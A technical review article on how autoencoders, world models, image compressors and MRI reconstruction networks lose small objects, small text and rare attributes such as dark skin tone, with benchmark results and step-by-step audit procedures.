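### How masking changes the code

A masked autoencoder typically hides 75% of an image, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and learns to predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. It is a kind of denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore a damaged input. According to Balestriero and LeCun, masking raises accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. They wanted to know which kinds of damage improve the learned representation.

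They proved that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel makes no difference in the linear case. With such noise, the best encoder ranks a component of variance v by

v² / (v + noise variance)

This never changes the order of the components. If the variances are 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and the noise variance is 4, the values are 12.8, 2, 0.2 and 0.015, so a two-number code keeps the first two components with or without the noise.

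Masking can change the order, because hiding a patch does the most damage where the image varies most. In the linear calculation, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, especially for small codes, but the best patch size differed for each dataset. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, masking reduced it unless the patches were single pixels.

The details of the mask also matter in large networks. Yang and colleagues hid blocks of 2 by 2 patches instead of single patches and raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 percentage points, measured with a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. A model can fill in single missing patches by copying from adjacent patches. Blocks of 8 by 8 patches gave poor results because the hidden content became unpredictable.

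*From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a random mask can cover a small object completely, leaving nothing visible from which to predict it. Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues instead hid randomly chosen principal components, each of which usually spans the whole image. On CIFAR-10, TinyImagenet and three medical datasets, this gave better classification than hiding patches. Hiding about 20% of the variance worked well on all five datasets, whereas the best share of patches to hide varied between datasets.

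### Reconstruction compared with prediction in latent space

Some methods train an encoder to match or predict codes instead of reconstructing pixels. Joint-embedding methods make two altered views of an image and train the encoder to give them similar codes, with some safeguard against giving every image the same code. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* analyses self-distillation, a form in which one encoder learns to predict the output of another. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture".

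Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved linear versions of both approaches. In their data, some components matter to the task and the rest are irrelevant noise. Training adds artificial noise to those same irrelevant components, with α² times their natural variance. If training alters the data in no other way and there is unlimited data, the conditions for learning the right components simplify to:

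reconstruction: α² > (largest irrelevant variance / smallest relevant variance) − 1

joint embedding: α² > 0

With an irrelevant variance of 16 and a relevant variance of 1, reconstruction needs artificial noise with α² above 15, while any amount is enough for joint embedding. This is because joint embedding ranks components by how consistent they are between the two views, regardless of their size. If the irrelevant components are weaker than the relevant ones, reconstruction needs no artificial noise, as expected from principal component analysis.

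When training also alters the relevant components, joint embedding needs a minimum amount of the right noise too. Reconstruction's requirement is then easier to meet if the irrelevant components are weak, and joint embedding's is easier if they are strong. More unlabelled data does not help a method that fails to meet its requirement. But with enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn to ignore the irrelevant components.

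Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasingly damaged images. Between the mildest and most severe damage, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding models, DINO and BYOL. This is only a loose test of the theory, because two of the three kinds of damage, pixelation and blur, remove detail rather than add strong irrelevant variation. The third, added noise, is closer to the theory, and with it the masked autoencoder lost 27.3%, DINO 12.7% and BYOL 16.1%.

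*VJEPA* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model predicting future codes from past ones will ignore noise however strong it is, whereas a reconstruction model has to encode noise that varies more than the signal. The paper compares reconstruction to principal component analysis and latent prediction to canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the directions in two sets of data that are most closely related.

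In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) examined that claim in a similar simulation. They mixed four signal variables and four distracting ones into 20 measurements, and gave each model a code of four numbers. As the distractors became stronger, a variational autoencoder's code lost the signal, while a JEPA model's code kept it. Even a random projection of the measurements did better than the autoencoder.

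With principal component analysis, the signal appeared in components 1 to 4 when the distractors were weak and in components 5 to 8 when they were strong, so a linear code of eight numbers would have held both the signal and the distractors. Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with a larger code. It reconstructs from all the numbers in the code but selects four of them to predict the next time step. This autoencoder matched or outperformed JEPA at most noise levels, though only in this small linear system.

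Training a model to predict codes doesn't guarantee that it keeps what a task needs either. *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that in a JEPA the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, and that the objective does not specify what the code should contain. If the encoder leaves a ball out of both, the predictor doesn't have to predict it, so the omission doesn't raise its error.

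## Checking whether small objects survive

A code can lose a small object, such as a ball, with little effect on the reconstruction error, so an engineer has to test whether the code kept the object. Researchers have built such tests for agents that plan inside a learned model of their surroundings and for the image compressors inside image generators.

### Early evidence from games and a robot

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so the agent can practise inside the model instead of the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built one for a car-racing game and one for a level of the shooting game Doom. A VAE compressed each 64-by-64-pixel colour frame into 32 numbers for Car Racing or 64 for Doom, and a second network predicted the numbers for the next frame. The VAE learned from frames of random play with a squared-error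 loss and had no information about how the agent scores points.

In Car Racing, the VAE failed to reproduce the tiles on the road, although the agent earns its reward by driving over them. In Doom, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't affect the game, but its reconstructions could show the wrong number of monsters.

Both agents still solved their tasks. The Car Racing agent averaged 906 points, with 900 needed, and the Doom agent survived for about 1,100 time steps, with 750 needed. The Car Racing agent probably needed only the outline of the road. A detail missing from the reconstruction is a good reason to test the agent on its task, but it doesn't prove that the agent will fail.

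That test has to take place in the real environment, because a score inside the world model can't show what the model lacks. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed almost all randomness from the Doom model, its monsters never fired. An agent trained there survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, no better than random play. The network that predicts codes caused this failure, but if a VAE dropped the fireballs, an agent could also score well in the model and fail in the game.

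Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, compared reconstruction error with performance on a real robot. The robot had to push a toy block 30 cm across a table, using a code that an autoencoder computed from camera images. Their autoencoder's code was 16 points in the image, each with two coordinates. A larger, more conventional autoencoder, also with 32 numbers in its code, had a lower reconstruction loss on new images (5.29 against 6.01). But the robot left the block an average of 24.3 cm from its target with that code, compared with 0.9 cm with the points and 4.6 cm with no camera.

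The conventional code may still have contained the block's position. The controller also failed when Finn and colleagues gave it all 16 of their own points, some of which tracked changes in lighting and camera exposure because that helps reconstruction. It worked only after they removed the unreliable points, with the same autoencoder and loss. A failed task therefore doesn't show that the object is missing from the code unless the code is also tested separately.

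### Object vanishing

In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) named the problem "object vanishing". It occurs when an autoencoder fails to encode an object that a task depends on, typically because the object is small. They studied Dreamer, an agent that learns by trial and error. Dreamer's world model learns to reconstruct each camera image from an internal state, and the agent chooses its actions based on that state. In several simulated tasks, the reconstructions omitted or misplaced small or thin objects. They attribute this to the pixel loss, which gives the encoder only a weak signal about such objects.

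The Dreaming agent learns its states without a decoder. It uses a form of contrastive learning in which its model predicts the agent's state up to three steps ahead, then has to pick the matching image from a batch. An object that distinguishes one image from another can help with this choice even if it covers few pixels.

They compared the agents on 15 tasks in four groups. Most come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robotics problems, each with a maximum score of 1,000.

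| Group | Task | Dreamer | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small key objects | Cup-catch | 698 | 925 |
| | Reacher-hard | 8 | 868 |
| | Finger-turn-hard | 264 | 752 |
| | UR5-reach | 652 | 845 |
| | Connector-insert | 169 | 629 |
| Larger key objects | Reacher-easy | 947 | 905 |
| | Finger-turn-easy | 689 | 661 |
| Thin poles | Pendulum-swingup | 432 | 811 |
| | Acrobot-swingup | 98 | 267 |
| | Cartpole-swingup-sparse | 317 | 465 |
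| Locomotion | Quadruped-walk | 441 | 719 |
| | Walker-walk | 955 | 469 |
| | Hopper-hop | 172 | 78 |

Reacher gives the clearest comparison, because its easy and hard versions differ in the size of the target that a jointed arm has to reach. Dreamer's score fell from 947 on the easy version to 8 on the hard one, while Dreaming's fell only from 905 to 868. Dreaming's score shows that an agent can learn to hit the smaller target, even though it is harder. Some of the other gaps are less certain, because each score averages only four training runs, and on Finger-turn-hard the standard deviation was above 300 for both agents.

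Removing the decoder was not enough to do well on Reacher-hard, where a version of Dreamer with a simpler contrastive loss scored only 115. Dreaming also relied on a linear model for predicting ahead and on random cropping, which shifts each training image by a few pixels. It scored 232 without the linear model and 11 without cropping.

Dreaming did worse than Dreamer on three of the four locomotion tasks. In those three, the camera follows the robot, so the agent has to judge its speed from the movement of the background. Okada and Taniguchi suspect that the robot's posture was enough to tell the images apart, so the contrastive loss gave the model little reason to encode the background. For Cheetah-run, they trained a separate decoder to turn Dreaming's states back into images, and the checkered floor was missing. A reconstruction loss favours keeping the floor because it covers so many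 pixels. Agents trained without a reconstruction loss also need to be tested for missing objects, but for different ones, such as the floor.

A separate decoder is a convenient way to inspect a code, but it can be misleading about small objects. If the decoder is trained with squared error, it may be slow to learn to draw a ball even when the code represents one. A probe that predicts the ball's position from the code is a safer test.

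### Busier backgrounds and smaller objects

Later versions of Dreamer do better on the standard tasks. DreamerV3, from 2023, scored 499 on Reacher Hard after a million steps, whereas the original Dreamer scored 8 after half a million. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) modified DreamerV3 to learn from predicting rewards and its own past actions instead of pixels. Their agent scored 733 on Reacher Hard. On Cup Catch, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, MuDreamer scored 931, about the same as DreamerV3's 957.

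Burchi and Timofte then replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of cars driving. MuDreamer still scored 905 on Cup Catch, but DreamerV3 scored 28, about the same as random actions. The ball was the same size as before, but the videos added a lot of other variation, which raises the level below which a component gets no bits. Even large objects could vanish. On Walker Run, DreamerV3's reconstructions showed details of the background but left out the robot's body.

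The DreamerV3 scores on plain backgrounds come from its developers, while those on video backgrounds come from Burchi and Timofte's reimplementation. That difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop. MuDreamer also did poorly on Reacher Hard with video backgrounds, scoring 14, close to DreamerV3's 11 and the 7 that random actions earn.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, kept the plain backgrounds and shrank the objects until they covered only a few pixels. Their benchmark, DMC-Subtle, has five tasks:

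- **Ball in Cup Catch:** the ball and the width of its string are a twelfth of their normal size.
- **Cartpole Swingup:** the pole is a twentieth of its normal width.
- **Finger Turn:** the target is half its normal size.
- **Point Mass:** the point that the agent moves is a sixth of its normal size.
- **Reacher:** the target is a third of its normal size.

R2-Dreamer, the agent that Morihira and colleagues built, has no decoder. It trains its internal state to match the image encoder's output. It first rescales each number in both to the same spread, so a number that varies little counts as much in the loss as one that varies a lot. R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard tasks. On the five tasks with shrunken objects, it did substantially better than DreamerV3 and the other agents in the comparison, a difference that an average over the standard tasks would not show.

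Morihira and colleagues also found that randomly shifting the training images, which is similar to Dreaming's cropping, helped R2-Dreamer slightly on the standard tasks but harmed it considerably on DMC-Subtle. Cropping had been essential to Dreaming on Reacher-hard, so the effect of shifting or cropping images depends on the method and on the size of the objects.

To see which parts of the image the agents relied on, the researchers covered different areas and measured how each agent's choice of action changed. They used the first frame of each episode, when the agent had no earlier frames to remember. In their two examples from Reacher, R2-Dreamer responded mainly when the target was covered, while the other agents responded to covering a wider range of areas.

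Leaving out the decoder also cut training time from 7.0 to 4.4 hours in Morihira and colleagues' own code. A designer can instead keep the decoder and use attention to guide what it reconstructs.

### Small text and faces in compressed images

Many image generators learn to produce small grids of codes instead of pixels. A compressor, often a VAE, encodes each training image as a grid for the generator to learn from, and the compressor's decoder turns the generator's grids into images. If the compressor can't preserve small letters, the generator has little chance of drawing them properly.

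*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these compressors preserve 76,126 pieces of text and 17,700 faces. It defined text size as the approximate size of one character divided by the length of the image's longer side. When the compressor receives images of 256 by 256 pixels, "small" characters are about 5 to 8 pixels across, "medium" ones 8 to 10, and "large" ones more than 10.

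The researchers first removed any text that a text recogniser couldn't read in the original images. They then compressed and rebuilt each image, cut out each remaining piece of text, and ran the recogniser on it. A word counted as correct only if every character matched, including capitals. For faces, they used a recognition network to measure the similarity between the original and rebuilt versions, where 1 meant a perfect match.

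The images have to be shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, which removes some detail. Wu and colleagues measured that loss separately by resizing the images without compressing them, which gives the best score a compressor could be expected to reach. The table shows the percentage of words the recogniser read correctly. The number after LlamaGen is the factor by which the compressor reduces the image's width and height.

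| Compressor | Small text | Medium text | Large text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen, 16 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.3 |
| LlamaGen, 8 | 4.4 | 17.9 | 66.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.3 | 72.2 | 92.7 |
| FLUX.1 | 50.7 | 82.1 | 94.9 |
| Resizing only | 86.1 | 94.7 | 98.4 |

FLUX.1 nearly matches plain resizing on large text but loses about two fifths of the small words that resizing leaves readable. Faces follow the same pattern, with FLUX.1 scoring 0.95 in similarity for large faces and 0.52 for small ones, compared with 0.98 and 0.85 for resizing alone.

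A compressor can have more error over the whole image and still preserve small objects better. On the text images, a compressor called UniTok had roughly 30% more squared error than the compressor in the image generator SDXL, judging by their average signal-to-noise ratios. Yet 13.5% of small words were still readable after compression with UniTok, compared with only 6.9% with SDXL's compressor.

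Wu and colleagues point out that text recognition can miss errors in contrast or colour because the word remains readable, so they recommend using their scores alongside the usual measures of image quality.

### Testing for an object of a given size

The same approach works for other objects, including the ball:

1. Sort the test items by their size in pixels at the resolution that the encoder receives. If there are too few small ones, make some by shrinking the object, as in DMC-Subtle.
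2. Score the item instead of the whole image. This could mean running a recogniser on the reconstruction or a probe on the code. In a simulator, it is also possible to render each scene with and without the ball. The squared error over the ball's pixels, divided by the error from showing only the background there, is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if the ball has vanished.
3. Run the same scoring on images that have been resized but not compressed, to find the best score that is possible.
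4. Repeat the test with codes of different sizes and, for an agent, with busier backgrounds. Then check the agent's performance in the real environment.

The results should include a score for each size, because an average can obscure poor results on small objects. In the TokBench results for FLUX.1, the average over all text is 75.9%, but half of the small words are unreadable.

### What larger codes recover, and at what cost

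Much of the lost detail comes back when the code is larger. For an image of height H and width W, a compressor that reduces each side by a factor f and stores C numbers in each cell of its grid has a code of

C × H × W / f² numbers.

Most of the compressors that Wu and colleagues tested differ in training data and design as well as size, but the general trend is clear:

| Compressor | f | C | Numbers for a 256 × 256 image | Small words read correctly |
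|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-AE | 32 | 32 | 2,048 | 1.4% |
| SDXL | 8 | 4 | 4,096 | 6.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 8 | 16 | 16,384 | 36.3% |
| FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 16,384 | 50.7% |

Size isn't everything, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 have equally large codes and their scores differ by 14 points.

Another way to enlarge the code is to give the same compressor a larger image. An image of 512 by 512 pixels produces four times as many cells as one of 256 by 256. For characters that take up 2% to 3% of the image's length, the larger size raised accuracy from 50.7% to 94.6% with FLUX.1 and from 6.9% to 62.9% with SDXL. Accuracy on images that were resized but not compressed rose from 86.1% to 98.2%, so the extra pixels explain only part of the improvement.

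Adding text-rich images to the training data helped much less than lowering the reduction factor. Wu and colleagues trained LlamaGen-type compressors on ImageNet, with and without 230,000 extra text-rich images. At a reduction factor of 16, the extra images raised accuracy across all text sizes from 3.0% to 3.9%. Lowering the factor to 8 without the extra images raised accuracy to 26.0%.

More recent compressors preserve small text better. *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its compressor's accuracy on small text is 16.93 percentage points higher than FLUX.1's. Both have a reduction factor of 8, but RoAR-VAE stores 32 numbers in each cell and FLUX.1 stores 16, so some of the improvement may come from the larger code rather than the new training method.

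The main drawback of a larger code is that it may be harder for the generator to learn. Yue and colleagues trained the same generator on codes from several compressors and measured how well its pictures matched written prompts. FLUX.1's compressor rebuilds images much more accurately than VA-VAE, a compressor trained partly to make its codes resemble the features of an image-recognition network. But the generator averaged 52.9 on three tests with FLUX.1's codes and 61.7 with VA-VAE's.

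RoAR-VAE avoids much of this conflict. During training, Yue and colleagues add noise to the code and require it to predict both the original image and the features of a recognition network. The generator averaged 63.9 with these codes, and the reconstructions were more accurate than FLUX.1's. A large code can therefore be easy to learn from, but here that required training objectives beyond ordinary reconstruction.

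The arrangement of the code also affects how much computing time the generator needs. The Qwen Team (2026) explains in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* that the generator's computation grows with the square of the number of cells. Doubling f leaves a quarter as many cells, which cuts this computation to about a sixteenth. Storing more numbers in each cell adds almost nothing, because the generator's first layer converts every cell to a fixed width.

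The team therefore built compressors with reduction factors of 16 and 32 and many more numbers per cell. For a 256 by 256 image, their codes compare with FLUX.1's as follows:

| Compressor | f | C | Cells | Numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |
| | 16 | 128 | 256 | 32,768 |
| | 32 | 128 | 64 | 8,192 |
| | 32 | 192 | 64 | 12,288 |

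A higher reduction factor doesn't always mean a smaller code. The smaller of the two models with a factor of 16 stores as many numbers as FLUX.1 but in a quarter as many cells. A test of how well detail survives compression should therefore report the size of the whole code as well as the reduction factor.

According to the Qwen Team, storing so many numbers in each cell can make the codes harder for a generator to learn, so they also trained the encoder to match features from a recognition network. They dropped the VAE's usual penalty on information because it limits what the code can hold. Their training data included billions of images, some of them artificial, with characters 5 to 20 pixels in size. Training on text over plain backgrounds prepared the model poorly for real pictures, so they placed the artificial text over ordinary images.

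The team reports that text stays legible at these high reduction factors, where earlier compressors typically fail. They considered TokBench too easy because its text is sparse and its characters are too large. Their own benchmark has about 3,000 document images in English and Chinese. It compares the results of whole-page text recognition before and after compression, so nobody has to label individual words.

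## Checking whether rare attributes survive

A property such as dark skin can cover much of an image and still disappear in compression if few training images have it, because the variance it contributes depends on how often it appears as well as its size. An average score over all images mostly reflects the common cases, so an engineer has to score each group of images separately to find what was lost.

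### An audit of nine face compressors

Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested whether neural image compressors preserve faces equally well across racial groups. A neural compressor is an autoencoder whose code fits in a short string of bits. Its training minimises

distortion + λ × (bits in the code)

The distortion is usually the MSE, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and file size. Qiu and colleagues used face images of 64 by 64 pixels. At 0.02 bits per pixel, close to the lowest rate they tested, a whole face is encoded in about 82 bits.

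| Compressor | Type | Trained for realism | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | VAE | No | 0.04–0.52 |
| Joint | VAE | No | 0.02–0.52 |
| GaussianMix-Attn | VAE | No | 0.03–0.45 |
| QRes | VAE | No | 0.01–0.70 |
| VarQRes | VAE | No | 0.10–0.51 |
| HiFiC | VAE with GAN | Yes | 0.04–0.52 |
| CDC | Diffusion | No | 0.01–0.55 |
| CDC-L2 | Diffusion | No | 0.15–0.50 |
| CDC-LPIPS | Diffusion | Yes | 0.07–0.52 |

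In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first trains to make its images harder to distinguish. A diffusion decoder starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the code.

The researchers trained the compressors on three collections of faces:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, more than 70% of them white.
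- FaceARG has over 175,000 faces, with roughly equal numbers from four groups that it labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.
- FairFace has over 100,000 faces, balanced across seven groups.

For testing, they used Racial Faces in the Wild, a collection with the same four groups as FaceARG. It has labels for skin type, eye type, nose type, lip type, hair type and hair colour. Skin type follows the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Qiu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each trait, ran it on the reconstructed faces and compared its accuracy across groups:

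bias = the largest value of accuracy(a) − accuracy(b) for any two groups a and b

If the classifier is right about 95% of faces in one group and 60% in another, with the other groups in between, the bias is 35 percentage points. For skin type, all the types that each make up at least 5% of a group were pooled, so an African face counted as an error only if the classifier gave it a skin type found in less than 5% of the African faces.

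The standard distortion scores were almost the same across the four groups. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is MSE on a logarithmic scale, gave nearly identical curves for all of them, as did SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. LPIPS, which compares features from a recognition network, was only slightly worse for African faces. But skin-type accuracy for African faces fell sharply at low bitrates, while it stayed fairly stable for the other groups. Bias also grew for hair type, mainly because of errors on African faces, and for eye type, because of errors on Asian faces. All nine compressors showed these trends to some degree.

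PSNR can miss such a change because it doesn't depend on the pattern of the errors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, lightening a whole face by 0.05 gives an MSE of 0.0025 and a PSNR of 26 decibels. Random errors in texture with a typical size of 0.05 give the same scores but leave the average skin tone unchanged.

The compressors' ranking depended on the attribute. The diffusion models had the most skin-type bias and HiFiC the least, but the order was reversed for eye type. So a compressor that does well on one attribute still needs testing on others.

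### Tracing the loss of skin tone

A fall in the classifier's accuracy could mean that the faces have changed or that the classifier works poorly on compressed images. To check, Qiu and colleagues compressed 60 African faces with GaussianMix-Attn at about 0.02 bits per pixel. After practice with the skin type scale, 100 people labeled the originals and another 100 labeled the compressed versions. People's accuracy in identifying the original skin type fell by 32%, and they tended to see the compressed faces as lighter. The classifier's accuracy fell even further.

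So the compressor had visibly changed the faces. But the volunteers labelled only African faces, so their answers don't show how much less other groups' faces changed.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the training data caused the bias. Training the Joint model on the balanced FaceARG dataset instead of CelebA reduced its bias at intermediate bitrates, but the bias still grew as the bitrate fell. Training on FairFace, which is also balanced, didn't help and sometimes made the bias worse, possibly because its faces have more varied poses and so are harder to reconstruct from few bits.

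Next, they trained the models on only the African faces in FaceARG. This reduced the bias in GaussianMix-Attn but had little effect on the others. They suspect the mix of skin types within the group was responsible. FaceARG has no skin-type labels, but in the test collection 58% of African faces have type 5 skin and 39% have type 6.

If the code doesn't record the exact shade, the decoder outputs an average, as it does for a ball in an uncertain position. Suppose 60% of the faces have a skin brightness of 0.4 and 40% have a brightness of 0.2. The average is 0.32, so the less common shade changes more, with the darker faces becoming 0.12 too light and the lighter ones 0.08 too dark.

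This is also why balancing a dataset by group doesn't balance it by attribute. If four groups are equally large and 39% of the African group has type 6 skin, African faces with type 6 skin make up only about 10% of the dataset. Type 3 is common in the other three groups, so the average face is still much lighter than most African faces.

Finally, they trained GaussianMix-Attn only on African faces with type 6 skin. The reconstructions matched the original skin colour better, and the classifier became more accurate at the lowest bitrate. This supports the idea that the training data cause some of the lightening. However, a decoder trained only on the darkest skin has no lighter shades to average in, so the results could improve even if the code didn't record skin type. This decoder would probably make lighter faces too dark. The photographs in this experiment also came from Racial Faces in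 the Wild instead of FaceARG, so skin type wasn't the only thing that changed.

Even with this model, the classifier labelled 30% of the type 6 faces as type 3. VAE-based compressors produce blurry images at low bitrates, so Qiu and colleagues blurred the original photographs without compressing them. The classifier then gave more than 30% of African faces a skin type that is rare in their group, compared with at most 6% of faces in the other groups. Some of the measured bias therefore came from the classifier.

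Qiu and colleagues attribute the fall in human accuracy to compression and the classifier's additional fall to its own bias, but the size of each part is uncertain. This attribution assumes that blur doesn't mislead people. It also depends on how the classifier was trained, which the paper describes in two ways. The discussion mentions a single classifier for all bitrates, while an appendix describes separate ones trained on the decompressed images at each rate. Classifiers trained on blurry images should be less sensitive to blur.

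### Group differences in face matching

In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) instead asked whether face-recognition software could still match a compressed face to the right person. They work for Innovatrics, which sells such technology, and their comparison included their own compressor.

The table shows the equal error rate for two groups in Color FERET, a collection of portraits with ethnicity labels. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Each compressed image was at most 1,024 bytes.

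| Group | Uncompressed | WebP | JPEG | JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.28% | 0.48% | 0.86% | 5.19% |
| Black | 0.98% | 1.42% | 2.30% | 9.85% |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 4.66 |

The group with more errors before compression also had more afterwards. JPEG 2000, which uses no neural network, made the difference much larger, so the problem isn't limited to learned compressors.

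In a second collection, where software had estimated each person's skin tone, JPEG 2000 widened the gap between skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, and no other compressor widened it by more than 1.7 points. Errors didn't increase steadily with darker skin, and the darkest tone was among the easiest to match. But that tone had only five people and the hardest tone to match had four, so the order could easily be due to chance.

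These results are compatible with the lightening that Qiu and colleagues found. Hurtik and Sochor used images of 112 by 112 pixels, so 1,024 bytes is about 0.65 bits per pixel, over 30 times the rate in the experiment with human volunteers. Software may also match a face correctly after its skin has been lightened. At 512 bytes, the largest gap between ethnic groups in Color FERET reached 8.3 to 12.3 points for JPEG, depending on the recognition network. A test at one file size can therefore miss gaps that appear at a smaller one.

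### Sharp images with a different meaning

Compressors trained to produce realistic images can replace missing detail with something sharp but wrong instead of a blur. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, call such an error a "miscompression" if it changes the meaning of an image or one of its details. They judge this by whether a person would describe the relevant part differently.

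In one photograph, HiFiC changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits remained clear, and text-recognition software also read the wrong number. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so a viewer would have been less likely to trust them.

Hofer and Böhme sorted the errors by what had happened to the image:

- Changes in amplitude affect brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail. A car's brake lights appeared to be off, a church tower lost its cross, and people disappeared from a park.
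- Changes in geometry move, rotate or distort something. A leaf came to look like a crack in the floor.
- Changes in shape alter an outline. An 8 looked like a 6, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round, which normally means that drivers may go in any direction.

They added a separate flag for symbols, such as digits, road signs and religious jewellery, where a small change can completely alter the meaning.

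These cases come from an inspection of 552 images from three datasets, compressed with five neural methods. The inspection shows that miscompressions happen, but not how often. Most occurred in small details, and images of one large object against a plain background were less prone to them.

Miscompressions are hard to find automatically because a wrong detail can look as natural as a correct one. When Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe the church tower before and after compression, the cross was missing from the second description. The same method failed to detect a change in a watch, which showed the time in the original but appeared switched off in the reconstruction.

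Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, measured realism and faithfulness separately. They built a diffusion-based compressor that can reduce a 256-by-256-pixel image to as few as 16 bits, and used a vision-language model to score the results out of 100. As the bitrate fell, the score for how recognisable the content was stayed between 86.7 and 87.2, while the score for how well it matched the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2. Checking the reconstructions without comparing them to the originals would therefore have revealed almost none of this loss.

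### Lesions missing from MRI scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has a similar problem, and a mistake can affect a diagnosis. A scanner builds an image from many measurements of its spatial frequencies, which takes minutes. To save time, hospitals can take only some of these measurements and have a neural network reconstruct the image. The information is then missing from the scan itself rather than lost in a learned code.

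Many different images fit an incomplete set of measurements. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues point out in *Mind the Detail* (2025) that a network may produce an image of healthy tissue because small abnormalities are rare in its training data. Checking the image against the measurements can't reveal this mistake if the healthy image and one with a lesion differ only in frequencies that the scanner skipped, because both fit the measurements equally well.

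The usual image scores are little help either. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, worked out how much a local error changes PSNR:

change in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels

Here f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is the MSE inside the lesion divided by the MSE elsewhere. A stroke lesion of 100 cubic millimetres is about 6 mm across, and in a brain of 1.4 litres, f is 0.00007. If r is 100, PSNR changes by only 0.03 decibels. This value of r is assumed, so the calculation shows that a network can lose a lesion with almost no change in PSNR, but not how often that happens.

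Mai and colleagues also reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction. They found only 18 with both an image score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. The true number may be higher because they classified the studies mainly from titles and abstracts.

According to *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020), the best networks in a 2019 competition failed to reconstruct some small abnormalities in knee scans, including tears in the meniscus. The paper considers two possible explanations. The incomplete measurements may have lost the abnormality, or they may have kept a faint trace that the network failed to restore. Improving the network can fix only the second problem.

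Testing whether reconstruction preserves individual lesions requires scans on which experts have marked them. *fastMRI+* (2021) provides 16,154 such marks on knee scans and 7,570 on brain scans. Morshuis and colleagues used the knee scans to test a method that searches for alternative reconstructions. Each alternative has to fit the measurements but differ from the first image in places where there might be an abnormality. A separate detection network found more of the marked abnormalities in three reconstructions per image from this method than in three from the standard methods, with no loss of average precision. But the test used this network instead of doctors, and it covered only the ten most common kinds of abnormality because there were too few examples of the others.

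The most recent large test with doctors is reassuring but not conclusive. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, Van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists look for cancer in scans from 120 patients. They simulated faster scans by removing measurements from full ones. The detection score in the table is the chance that a radiologist rates a random patient with significant cancer as more suspicious than a random patient without it.

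| Scan | Detection score | Perceived quality, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.86 | 2.74 |
| 3 times faster | 0.82 | 2.84 |
| 6 times faster | 0.80 | 2.81 |

The radiologists thought the faster scans looked at least as good, but their detection scores were lower with them. The decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with only 25 cases of clinically significant cancer, the study could have missed a real loss. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full and sixfold scans ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. When radiologists also had a second type of scan at normal speed, the scores were closer, at 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85.

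Learned reconstruction can also help people who read scans. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compares two learned methods by having three readers look for tumours that had spread to the brain. The newer method, which also increases resolution, raised the average detection score from 0.797 to 0.842. All three readers had fewer false alarms with it, but the share of tumours they found didn't change significantly.

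### How to audit an attribute

The same procedure can be used for skin tone, brake lights or lesions:

1. Name the attribute and the groups to compare. Count how many training images have the attribute within each group, since equal group sizes can hide a shortage.
2. Measure the attribute in each group at several bitrates, or several scan speeds, including the lowest that people will use. Report each group's accuracy and size as well as the largest gap, because a group of four or five people can produce a large gap by chance.
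3. Run the measuring tool on originals that have been blurred but not compressed. If its accuracy falls more for one group, some of the measured bias comes from the tool. For a compressor that produces sharp images, use damage that resembles its own errors.
4. Have people check a sample from every group. Ask some to label the originals, others the reconstructions and others the blurred originals, so that the effect of blur on human judgement is also known. For medical scans, the people should be specialists, and the sample should include small and rare lesions.

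## Choosing an objective that keeps what matters

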